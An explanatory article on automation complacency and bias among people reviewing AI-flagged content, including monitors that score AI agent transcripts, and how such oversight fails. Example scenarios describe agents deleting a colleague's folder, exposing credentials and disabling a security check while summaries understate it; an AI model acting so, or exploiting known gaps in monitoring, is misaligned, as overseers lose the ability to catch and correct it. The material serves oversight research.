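# Automation complacency and human review of AI-flagged content

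## Human review of AI flags and how it can fail

Automation complacency is the tendency of people overseeing an automated system to check it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Much of the research on it comes from cockpits, control rooms and radiology, where a person has to notice when a system that is usually right makes a mistake. Content moderation now works in a similar way, with software flagging posts or adverts that may break a rule and a person deciding what to do about them.

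AI companies have begun to do the same with agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Each session leaves a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did, and a second model checks it for signs of misconduct. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), such monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally.

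Human reviewers come in near the end of this process and often see the software's assessment of a case before forming their own. If that makes them look less closely, the human check is weaker than it appears. Research on moderation itself has not settled the matter. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) identifies 14 factors from the literature that influence meaningful human involvement in semi-automated moderation, but concludes that researchers do not understand well enough what drives the quality of decisions made jointly by people and software.

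### From score to decision

In a monitoring pipeline, an AI monitor scores content or agent activity and sends some of it to people. For a social media post, the score is usually an estimate of how likely the post is to break a given rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. For an agent transcript, the score may be a severity rating instead. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research inserted failures such as exposed credentials and unwanted deletions into real coding sessions, then had 16 language models rate the sessions from 1 to 10.

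Next the pipeline compares the score with one threshold, or often two. Under the policy in Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system could remove a post automatically when a violation was nearly certain, and ranked less certain cases for people to review. Reviewers therefore receive the posts in the middle band, where the monitor's classification is least certain. Posts that score below the lower threshold stay up without anyone looking at them. Meta has since begun to move more of the work to software. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased shift to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently beat the old ones in testing, with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions.

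When a post crosses the lower threshold, the monitor flags it as something that may break a rule or be harmful, and it joins a queue that may also contain items from other sources. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) explains that volunteer moderators on Reddit work through one list that combines user reports with the output of AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts against fixed patterns. Larger platforms sort the queue. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes software that sends each item to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, and puts potential offline harm and fast-spreading violations first.

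A flagged item's position in the queue can determine whether anyone reviews it. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated a pipeline for Twitter in which moderators reviewed the highest-scored posts first. With the staffing Twitter had reported, this prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that, when AI agents are monitored, later filters can discard a transcript after the monitor has flagged it, so a high flagging rate does not guarantee that a person sees the case.

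When the post reaches the front of the queue, the reviewer sees it with the monitor's verdict, which may be shown as a label, a score, a highlight, a summary or an explanation. Even in a bare queue, the reviewer knows that something about each item looked suspicious, but most interfaces show more. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes the review page of a company that generates short video adverts from product listings. The reviewer sees the advert, a set of questions about it, the catalogue photos and the product's listed facts. When the verdict is shown, a flagged question also has an "Auto-flagged" tag and the AI judge's scene-by-scene findings. A thumbs-up copies a finding into the reviewer's own answer.

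When reviewers can simply approve the AI's suggested label, agreeing is the quickest way to fill in the form. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers see a suggested label and highlighted claims from a language model. To reduce automation bias, the system makes them pick a label from the full set of options rather than approve the suggestion. Designers also choose when to show the AI's verdict. It can appear while the reviewer first examines the item (concurrent display) or only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgment (delayed display).

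The reviewer then decides what to do, which for a post is usually to remove it or leave it up. For a transcript, the reviewer judges whether the agent's behaviour is a real concern and chooses a response, typically after the agent has already acted.

### Complacency and bias

Independent search is the reviewer's own examination of an item beyond what the AI's verdict points to. It might mean reading the thread above a post, or the commands before and after the highlighted one in a transcript. Complacency is doing less of this search than the situation warrants. Some reduction in checking is sensible when a system is very reliable and little is at stake, and the next section discusses how much.

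Automation bias means following an automated system's output when other available evidence contradicts it. It overlaps with complacency because the reviewer need not have looked at that evidence. Suppose a monitor's summary of a session reads "agent cleared temporary files" while the log shows that the agent deleted a colleague's folder. A reviewer who reads only the summary and closes the case is both complacent and biased. One who opens the log, sees the deletion, and still closes the case, assuming there must be a reason for the monitor's summary, is biased but not complacent. A reviewer who habitually reads only summaries may be complacent for months without making an error, as long as the summaries happen to be correct.

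Researchers long treated automation complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention playing a central role. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. These conclusions predate language-model monitors by more than a decade, and the finding about competing tasks may not fully apply to a moderator who has one queue and therefore one kind of task. A long queue and a quota could still plausibly strain attention in much the same way.

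Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong verdict from the automation.

### How a reviewer can get a flagged item wrong

Suppose a monitor flags an agent's session because the agent printed a password to a public log, and rates the severity 3 out of 10.

A flagged password may be a dummy from a test file. A reviewer who confirms the flag without checking makes a commission error, and somebody spends a day investigating a false alarm. In content moderation, the same error harms the person whose legitimate post is removed.

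If the password is real, the reviewer may still dismiss the flag, perhaps after closing forty dummy-password cases that morning. This mistake is not automation bias, because the reviewer is rejecting the monitor's flag. But it can still happen because the reviewer looked for too little evidence, and training reviewers only to distrust the monitor would make it more common.

A reviewer can also correctly confirm a flag but miss a second problem that the AI's verdict does not mention, such as the agent switching off a security check two hundred lines further down the transcript. This is an omission error, even though the reviewer judged the flag itself correctly. Long transcripts create many opportunities for such errors.

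Finally, the password may open a live customer database, in which case the severity should have been 9. A reviewer who accepts the 3 correctly agrees that something went wrong but still makes a commission error, because the case now goes to the slow pile. A monitor that rates systematically low would cause this mistake repeatedly. It would also push some serious cases below the threshold, where no reviewer could correct them.

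In the study by Agarwaal and colleagues, people reviewing adverts accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings that a product looked wrong. On a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of its flags were correct. The two figures come from different adverts, so the gap between them does not reliably measure commission errors. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the review round and 47% in the separate set, so the review round probably held more real defects, and more of the flags were probably right. The reviewers also rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags, so they did not accept everything.

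The same data contain hints of omission errors. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge had not flagged were marked by just one reviewer each, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Some of those lone marks may have been mistaken, and reviewers may have agreed on the flagged problems partly because they all read the same finding. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if people mostly find what the judge's verdict points to. By contrast, reviewers found most of the script problems themselves, on a page where the script question appeared whether or not the judge had raised anything.

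Reviewers see a violation that the monitor misses only if a user reports the post or a moderator happens to find it. Reviewing flagged posts more carefully would not catch these violations, so they are failures of the monitor and its threshold rather than reviewer errors.

### How often the flag is wrong

Which of these errors matters most depends on flag precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations. Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. If p is the share of all items that are violations, r the share of violations that the monitor catches, and f the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags, then

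precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

A monitor that checks 1,000,000 items, 1,000 of which are violations, may catch 900 of the violations and still produce many false flags, because even a small error rate adds up across the 999,000 legitimate items.

| Legitimate items wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Flag precision | Violations never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | about 15% | 100 |
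| 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | about 64% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | about 90% | 100 |

A monitor that correctly clears 99.5% of legitimate items thus produces more than five false alarms for every real violation it flags. If the platform also removes the clearest violations automatically, precision in the human queue falls further. For example, if it removes 500 of the 900 true flags this way and no false alarms, reviewers are left with 400 violations among 5,395 items, or about 7%.

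Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold on any classifier they tried gave both high precision and high recall (the share of violations caught). The classifiers were better at ranking tweets, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. Those averages imply that a review queue of these top-scoring tweets would contain roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. Many of the false alarms were hard to distinguish from hate speech, such as abuse that didn't target a group identity or posts that quoted hate to object to it. GPT-5.1, a later and more general model, caught much of the hate speech only at very low precision.

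Newer systems do better on some kinds of content. Meta reported in March 2026 that its AI caught more than twice as much adult solicitation that broke its rules as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In the first row of the table, a 60% cut in false flags would raise the share of flagged items that are real violations from 15% to about 31%, so most of the queue would still be legitimate content.

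Where violations are common, a much cruder monitor can reach similar precision. The advert judge reached 46% precision on a set where roughly a quarter of the scenes were defective, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of the clean ones.

So when a verdict in a flagged queue is wrong, it is usually a false alarm. Many studies of complacency instead examine silent failures, in which the automation misses a fault without warning and the operator, who has stopped checking, misses it too. In the example above, the 100 silent failures never enter the queue. Reviewers encounter silent failures only within flagged items, when the verdict omits a second problem or understates the severity.

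Precision also changes reviewers' incentives. At 15% precision, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 85% of the time, but would let through all 900 violations that the monitor had caught. At 90% precision, the lazy policy is to confirm every flag. A finding that people tend to agree with a usually correct aid may therefore apply to the 90% queue but not to the 15% queue, where the tendency could even reverse.

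### Does showing the verdict do harm?

In a monitoring pipeline, it matters whether seeing the AI's verdict makes reviewers search less on their own, and whether searching less causes them to make more errors when the verdict is wrong. Reviewers might search less without making more errors if they skip only the searches that would have found nothing.

In the advert study, the majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when the judge's findings were on screen. Two reviewers who later saw the same adverts with the findings hidden marked it wrong in 26% on average. One of the two had reviewed these adverts both ways, and went from 57% with the findings to 19% without. Seeing the findings clearly changed what people marked. But nobody had established which scenes were truly defective, so, as Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge, their data cannot show whether the extra marks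 were real faults that people overlook when unaided or false flags that they accepted.

Review times do not, on the surface, suggest that people searched less when they saw the AI's findings. The median review took 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 without, though the first figure includes the time needed to read and vote on each finding. Unaided review also changed over time. With findings hidden, the reviewer who had seen the adverts both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts but 12% in the last 20, while their median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings shown, the same person's marking rate stayed roughly level. A fair test has to compare a reviewer who sees a verdict with the tired and hurried reviewer who would otherwise do the job, on items whose true status is already known.

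## Why a displayed verdict might reduce search, and when that is reasonable

A reviewer who sees "severity 3" at the top of a transcript has less reason to read every line than one who starts with no information. Whether reading less is sensible or complacent depends on why reviewers do it and how much reading the case needed.

### The attentional model

The standard explanation is the attention-based model that Parasuraman and Manzey propose in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The model starts with complacency potential, their term for a person's tendency, before seeing any particular case, to check a given system lightly. This tendency depends on both the person, for instance their general attitude to technology, and the system. A long, steady record of reliability raises it.

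Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. A tired reviewer with a full queue gains more from skipping a check than a rested one with time to spare. Under that pressure, reviewers pay less attention to the raw evidence and more to the automation's output. They may not open the log, or may scroll through it without taking it in, which leaves the same record as a proper check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines how people oversee AI agents over repeated interactions, describes a similar risk that users can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgment.

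At this point the reviewer has learned less about the case than the evidence would allow. This has no consequences if the verdict is right, but if it is wrong, the reviewer is likely to make an omission or commission error.

Each case that closes without visible trouble raises the reviewer's trust in the system, which raises complacency potential, so the reviewer checks the next case less carefully. Noticing an error has the opposite effect, but a reliable system produces many uneventful cases for every noticed error, so reviewers mostly drift towards checking less. In moderation, the uneventful cases may include undiscovered mistakes. A moderator who removes a legitimate post may never hear about the mistake unless the user appeals, and will count the case as another success for the system.

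Error-free experience can mislead people even without automation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, recounts a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site without trouble while trains were running, and they assumed they could do it again after lunch, although one safe walk was very weak evidence about the chance of meeting a train.

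Reviewers might also drift in this way without forming any opinion about the monitor. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the basic decline in monitoring with a simulated network of simple units that learns from experience. If people's checking declines through a similar kind of learning, reminding them that the monitor is fallible may do little. Handing control back to the operator from time to time, a remedy the same paper describes, has more empirical support. In a monitoring pipeline, that could mean sending reviewers some items without a verdict.

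Skill may decline as well as attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the abilities that oversight requires, leaving people least prepared for the rare events when they are most needed. On this view, a moderator would be worse at reading raw logs after a year of approving summaries, even when trying hard.

### Anchoring and highlights

A verdict can also distort the judgment of a reviewer who reads everything. Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or answer to pull later estimates towards it. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave much higher estimates, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant.

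A reviewer who sees "severity 3" might search the whole transcript and still rate it 4, when they would otherwise have rated it 8. Telling this reviewer to read more would not help, because they have already searched everything. Showing the verdict later should help more, since the reviewer has nothing to anchor on at first, though they could still move towards the verdict once they see it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists anchoring separately from complacency and automation bias among the effects that designers should prevent. Some of the evidence most relevant to a monitoring pipeline comes from AI judges rather than people. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites an experiment in which earlier numerical scores kept influencing language models even after a warning to disregard them. Lijo also cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions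 restored the reviewer models' ability to find flaws, but warning against them did not. If people respond similarly, hiding a verdict would protect their judgment better than a warning that it may be wrong.

A related mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a monitor flags a line because it contains the word "password", and the reviewer looks at the line, sees the word and feels doubly sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. In the model, a person who correctly accounts for the overlap always adds something to the AI's judgment. If the person ignores the overlap, an AI above a certain level of capability does better alone than with that person's help. When the two sources of information are largely redundant, this happens whenever the AI is better than the unaided person. A reviewer who reads only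 the passages the verdict points to makes the overlap about as large as it can be. Much of the value of a second opinion therefore comes from independent search.

Highlights can change where people look without changing how long they look. A coloured band on line 212 of a transcript draws the reviewer's eye before they have decided how much to trust the monitor. They may still spend five minutes on the transcript, but four of those minutes around that line. This helps if the highlight marks the only problem, but a second problem elsewhere may get less attention than it would have in an unmarked transcript. This can happen even to a reviewer who distrusts the monitor, because the natural way to refute a flag is to study the line it marks.

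Total review time is therefore a poor measure of search. In the advert study, reviews took longer when the judge's findings were on screen, but the reviewers may still have examined less of each advert for themselves. A record of which scenes they replayed would be more informative.

### When checking pays

None of this settles whether looking less is a mistake. From a cost-benefit point of view, a search is worth making when

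p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that a search would reveal the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the resources a search uses. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time.

Suppose a search takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and each error caught saves 100 minutes. Searching then saves time on average when the chance of a wrong verdict is above 1.25%.

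| Chance that the verdict is wrong (p) | Expected saving from a search (p × d × L) | Cost (c) | Worth searching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 minutes | 1 minute | No |
| 2% | 1.6 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |
| 10% | 8 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |
| 85% | 68 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |

The last two rows are for a plain "violation" verdict in queues with a flag precision of 90% and 15%. Even at 90%, skipping the search makes sense only if the harm from a wrongful decision is less than 12.5 times the effort of searching. That might hold for some spam, but is unlikely to hold for an account ban. The argument that people may reasonably stop checking a very reliable system is therefore weak for most flags, because few are that reliable.

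The argument is stronger for problems that the verdict leaves out. Perhaps only one flagged transcript in 200 contains a serious second problem. With the other figures unchanged, searching for it is worthwhile only if catching it saves more than 250 minutes. Finding that an agent switched off a security check would probably justify the search, but finding a dummy password in a second file would not.

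The relevant p is the probability that the verdict is wrong in the case at hand, which can differ greatly from the monitor's average error rate. If a summary mentions "temporary files" and the log shows a folder with a colleague's name, that probability is high, but the reviewer has to open the log to see the name. A quick look at the raw evidence can be worthwhile even when a full search is not, because it shows which cases need one.

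Searching also takes the reviewer's time and may put them behind a quota, while the loss from an error usually falls on a user or the company. If the quota makes a minute of searching feel like two, then c is 2 for the reviewer, who no longer gains by checking the 2% case. A reviewer who has become worse at searching also has less reason to search. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected saving in the 2% case drops from 1.6 minutes to 0.8.

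The word "complacency" covers two problems that the formula separates. Some reviewers underestimate p and need accurate information about the monitor's errors. Others know the error rate but set L low or c high, and then the company should look at its quotas and incentives. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the term "complacency" with people's perception of risk and their tolerance of it.

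Some evidence suggests that people adjust their checking to expected need. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) reports observations of railway signallers working with automation, who monitored actively mostly between interventions and more passively when things were quiet. The researchers think it likely that signallers process information actively when they believe a decision may be coming, though they could not determine how much attention passive monitoring involved. Signallers at the same workstations, in similar conditions, also differed considerably. If their monitoring was purely rational, they would have to have differed in how they judged the risks or in how much effort monitoring required of them.

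### Why misses alone do not show complacency

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki raised the main objection to the research on complacency. An operator watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, and something may go wrong on another meanwhile. Even an operator who follows an ideal schedule of looking will therefore miss some failures. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than the ideal schedule required.

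The same is true of a review queue. With 10,000 verdicts, an error rate of 0.5% and the times used above, a reviewer should not search any of the cases, because searching them all would take 10,000 minutes to save 4,000. The reviewer will then miss all 50 errors. With an error rate of 2%, the reviewer should search every case, and will find 160 of the 200 errors and miss 40. Both choices are reasonable given those times, but they lead to nearly the same number of misses, so a count of misses would not reveal whether a reviewer was searching.

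In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki also object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be a fault in the system's design. A moderator with 20 seconds per post has little choice about how thoroughly to search.

Later definitions incorporated part of this objection. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), definitions generally agree that complacency involves monitoring that is suboptimal or below a normative rate and that leads to performance failures. But the paper also notes that researchers have often measured complacency only by missed or late detection of errors, which is the inference Moray and Inagaki rejected. Requiring a failure also excludes a reviewer who reads only the summaries, if those summaries happen to be correct.

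Old results can look different when compared with a norm for how people should divide their attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, then compares earlier participants with it. People using constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the formula above, a higher error rate always makes a search more valuable. Researchers who disagree about the right amount of looking will disagree about who is complacent, even with identical data.

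The objection is weaker against a comparison between showing and hiding a verdict. If the same reviewers miss more problems on the same kind of items when they see the verdict, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the display caused the extra misses, whether or not the reviewers were complacent. The company would still need to know how much time the display saved and how serious the extra misses were, because a large time saving can justify a small rise in errors.

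### Is complacency a folk model?

Other critics doubt that the concept of complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that has passed into science without becoming more precise. They argue that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the concept down into things researchers can measure. The definitions that Aerossurance lists give this argument some support, because they describe complacency in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a low index of suspicion, none of which is much easier to observe.

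Their second complaint is that no evidence can refute a folk model. Complacency explains why an operator missed a fault, and its absence explains why the operator caught one. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) makes a similar complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which connects complacency with biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Dekker cites John Flach's older warning that such explanations are circular. An investigator may infer from an accident that the pilot had lost awareness, then cite that loss as the cause.

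Dekker and Hollnagel also warn that folk models spread easily to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend that researchers focus less on uncertain inferences about states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance. They were still criticising their field two decades later in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024).

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the criticism by defending three concepts, situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that these concepts rest on a large body of experiments, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-report and distinguish them from performance itself. They also rejected the charge that the concepts are unfalsifiable. Complacency was not one of the three, so the reply supports it only indirectly, through its connection with trust.

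The charge of circularity applies to any study that infers complacency from misses and then uses it to explain them. It doesn't apply if researchers measure search separately. Suppose the trade-off between effort and errors justifies opening the log in 60% of cases. A reviewer who opens it in 5% is checking too little, even if every verdict happens to be right, and one who opens it in 60% is checking enough, even after a miss. Measured search rates could therefore contradict a claim that a reviewer is or isn't complacent. In practice, it is hard to estimate p, d and L well enough to establish that 60% is the right figure.

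The warning about overgeneralising is harder to answer. Evidence that pilots check a reliable instrument too rarely does not show that moderators check an unreliable flag too rarely. It gives researchers a mechanism to look for, but they still have to find the effect in moderators.

### How much checking is enough

In the simple formula, a reviewer either searches or doesn't, but real reviewers also decide when to stop searching. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* models this decision for someone checking an AI's draft for errors.

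In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error that is present rises quickly at first and then levels off. After V minutes it is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. L is now the cost of an error that escapes minus the cost of repairing one that the checker finds, in minutes. At the start, a minute of looking saves about pL/κ minutes, so if this is less than one, the checker should not begin. The break-even error rate is therefore p† = κ/L. Above that rate, every further minute is worth less than the one before, because an error that was there would probably have turned up already. The checker should stop when the next minute would save only one minute, which happens at

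V = κ ln(p/p†)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes. The break-even rate is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft, and if 1% are wrong, it is less than one minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A checker who responds optimally to a better AI therefore works faster but lets through just as many errors, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. So if the rate of escaped errors stays the same after an upgrade, that is not a sign of complacency, even if the reviewer spends far less time on each item.

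In this model, trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. A checker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, provided the true rate is high enough that they still check a little. But they also let through ten times as many errors, so the net loss is about 33 minutes per draft. A checker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

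The model also shows why uneventful experience is a poor reason to stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Unchecked drafts provide no such evidence, but in Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop they add as much to the reviewer's confidence as drafts that were checked and found clean.

The exact formulas depend on how search works. Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails with differently shaped detection curves, but overtrust leads to less checking and more escaped errors for any curve. More importantly for moderation, the model has no false alarms and at most one error per draft, so it fits a reviewer searching a transcript for something the monitor missed better than one deciding whether a flag is justified.

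### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo then tested two of the model's predictions with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and no human participants. The reviewer checked short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, that a smaller model had written from company filings. Each brief had either no error or one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time, so the number of lookups measured its search directly. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours. Under those assumptions, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

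When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but almost always looked up either everything or nothing. At 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 10% and above, it looked up all nine figures in every review.

In the test of overtrust, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. Lijo ran the same briefs once telling the reviewer the true error rate and once telling it the rate was 3%. With the false rate, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. It missed the error in nine of the 12 briefs that had one, but missed none when it knew the true rate. Using the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

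All the extra errors came from reduced search. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but then checked nothing.

The reviewer's choice was reasonable given what it had been told. At an error rate of 3%, a full check takes 27 minutes and avoids an expected loss of 18 minutes. The mistake came from the information the reviewer was given, and a conscientious human reviewer who overestimated a monitor's accuracy could make the same one.

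Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, so it does not establish how far they would cut their search. The reviewer's instructions listed every cost, and it often wrote out the calculation, whereas a moderator seldom knows the monitor's error rate and has no agreed cost for a missed violation. The reviewer's mistakes also came from a single false number given at the start of each session, while Parasuraman and Manzey's model concerns people who arrive at such a number themselves, over months of cases in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

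## Simulator experiments with pilots, operators and students

Most experiments on whether people check automation too little have used simulators. In a simulator, researchers can insert an automation error at a chosen moment, so they know what the right response was. They can also run the same events without automation to see how many errors people make without it.

### Missed events on a busy screen

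The first experimental evidence that automation can make people miss faults came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people perform a flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine detected only some of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. The share it detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied.

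The result does not fit neatly with the idea that a good record leads people to check less. Some of the constant automation performed poorly throughout, so its users had many chances to notice failures. People may pay less attention to a predictable system than to a changeable one, whatever its quality.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. They missed failures when steering and managing fuel competed for their attention.

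Parasuraman and colleagues compared different kinds of automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared automation with no automation in a study published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

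Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), and only one of them followed none. The aid still improved their overall score.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
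|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row follows from the other two, and it makes the unaided students look slightly better because they had no wrong instructions to follow. On these figures, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and removed about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20% of events. This is only a rough estimate, because people would probably have relied less on a worse aid.

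The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive trust is not an obvious explanation for these errors. They thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. They believed it was wrong about three times as often as it was, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicting those instructions were on the same screen.

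One possible explanation is that a wrong button press had very little consequence for the students, since they were taking part for course credit. Another is that they felt the aid was responsible. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered that question after the task, so their answers may have partly described how they had already behaved. Presentation slides from the National Academies separate trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is a behaviour, and report that the correlation between the two is often low. So a survey of how much reviewers trust a monitor would be a poor guide to how much they check it.

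### Counting what operators open

None of these results shows how much people looked, and Moray and Inagaki objected that misses alone cannot establish this. A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured it directly, using a simulation called AutoCAMS.

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally runs by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to send a repair order for the right fault. Operators can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, but each of these is hidden until they click on it and disappears again after 10 seconds. Researchers can therefore see from the record of clicks which evidence an operator opened before accepting the diagnosis.

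The researchers then compared this record with the readings an operator would need to confirm or rule out the diagnosis for each fault. The simplest faults required two readings and others required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test interventions in the system, to distinguish between faults with similar symptoms. An operator who opened two of four necessary readings would score 50%. The score doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis was right, but it assumes that a complete check is always worth making.

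In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used this measure with 56 engineering students, who spent a day learning the system and passed a test on it. The next day, 14 worked without an aid and 42 with one. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

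Over the 18 correct diagnoses, the students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that might be useful, but kept opening about 93.5% of those that were strictly necessary. A researcher who counted all clicks might have concluded that the students were becoming complacent, when they were mostly learning which readings they could skip.

They also checked a little less when checking took more work. Their score fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest. Both changes are roughly what one would expect from people who weigh the effort of a search against its value.

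The wrong diagnosis nevertheless misled 18 of the 42 students with an aid, although 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues compared the students who caught the wrong diagnosis with those who didn't. Both groups opened similar numbers of readings, but students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Students who missed it spent about as long as usual, even though the readings now contradicted the aid. They seem to have checked the readings without taking in the numbers.

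To test this, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had actually been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, but could give no clear reason.

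Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. The comparison supports the idea that those who accepted the diagnosis had looked at the readings without taking them in, but it rests on a handful of people. Someone who has noticed something odd also has a reason to remember it. Some of those who accepted the diagnosis may have taken in the number at first, then misremembered it to fit their decision.

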